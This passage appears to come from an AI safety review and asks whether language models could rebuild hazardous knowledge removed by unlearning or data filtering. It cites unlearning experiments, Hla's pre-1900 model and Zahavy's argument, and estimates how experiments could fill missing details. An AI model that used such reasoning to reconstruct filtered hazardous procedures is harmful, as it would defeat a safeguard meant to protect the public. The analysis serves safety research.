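Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate after unlearning as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent. That would be reasonable if unlearning had done no other damage, but in some cases it clearly had. After Gemma unlearned the Hungarian algorithm, a method for matching workers to jobs, its score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 53%, so weaker reasoning may explain some of its failures. These models are also much smaller than the best current ones, so the nine failures are weak evidence of what a frontier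 model could reinvent.

### The argument from first principles

People once had to discover all the knowledge that developers now want to delete, and a capable enough model could in principle rediscover it by reasoning from the physics and chemistry still in its training data. Developers could prevent this only by deleting the general science too or by making the model worse at reasoning, and either would make it less useful. Out-of-context reasoning gives the argument some support, since models have inferred simple facts that no training document stated. But the idea that a model could derive a whole specialist subject is still conjecture, because nobody appears to have shown a model doing so after training without that subject.

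Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed testing this by training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes a smaller attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla, who used a model trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of the time it failed, producing plausible language about physics without a working explanation.

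Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that failures like this are to be expected. Deduction draws conclusions from premises, so it can't supply the premises. Induction finds rules in large numbers of observations, and Einstein had very few. That leaves abduction, the invention of a new explanation, which Zahavy thinks current language models are structurally unable to do. This is a position paper with no experiment, and its strong claim became harder to defend in May 2026, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. The computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom 张 quotes, called the result a genuine conceptual advance but noted that it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

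A model may be able to rebuild deleted knowledge by combining existing ideas. Rebuilding a hazardous procedure would usually mean applying known principles to a known kind of problem, which doesn't take a scientific revolution. A model could therefore fail Hassabis's test and still rebuild much of what a filter removed.

Much practical knowledge doesn't follow from principles and has to be measured, such as which temperature gives a good yield or which supplier's material contains a troublesome impurity. If a process has ten settings and general chemistry narrows each one to five plausible values, about 9.8 million combinations remain, and more reasoning won't identify the right one. Reasoning also can't supply arbitrary details such as the name of a laboratory strain.

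Tacit knowledge, which practitioners learn by doing and seldom write down, is also hard to deduce. This is a weaker argument for filtering than it may seem, because an unfiltered model also lacks whatever nobody wrote down. Filtering adds protection only for details that the deleted documents contained and the remaining ones don't.

Experiments can replace some of the missing details. If a user can check each of the ten settings separately, 50 trials are enough to test every value, and the model can suggest what to try next. In software, an agent can run such trials itself in minutes, which may be one reason hacking skill is so hard to filter out. In chemistry or biology, trials require a laboratory, materials and time, so a missing measurement remains an obstacle even if the model gets the theory right.
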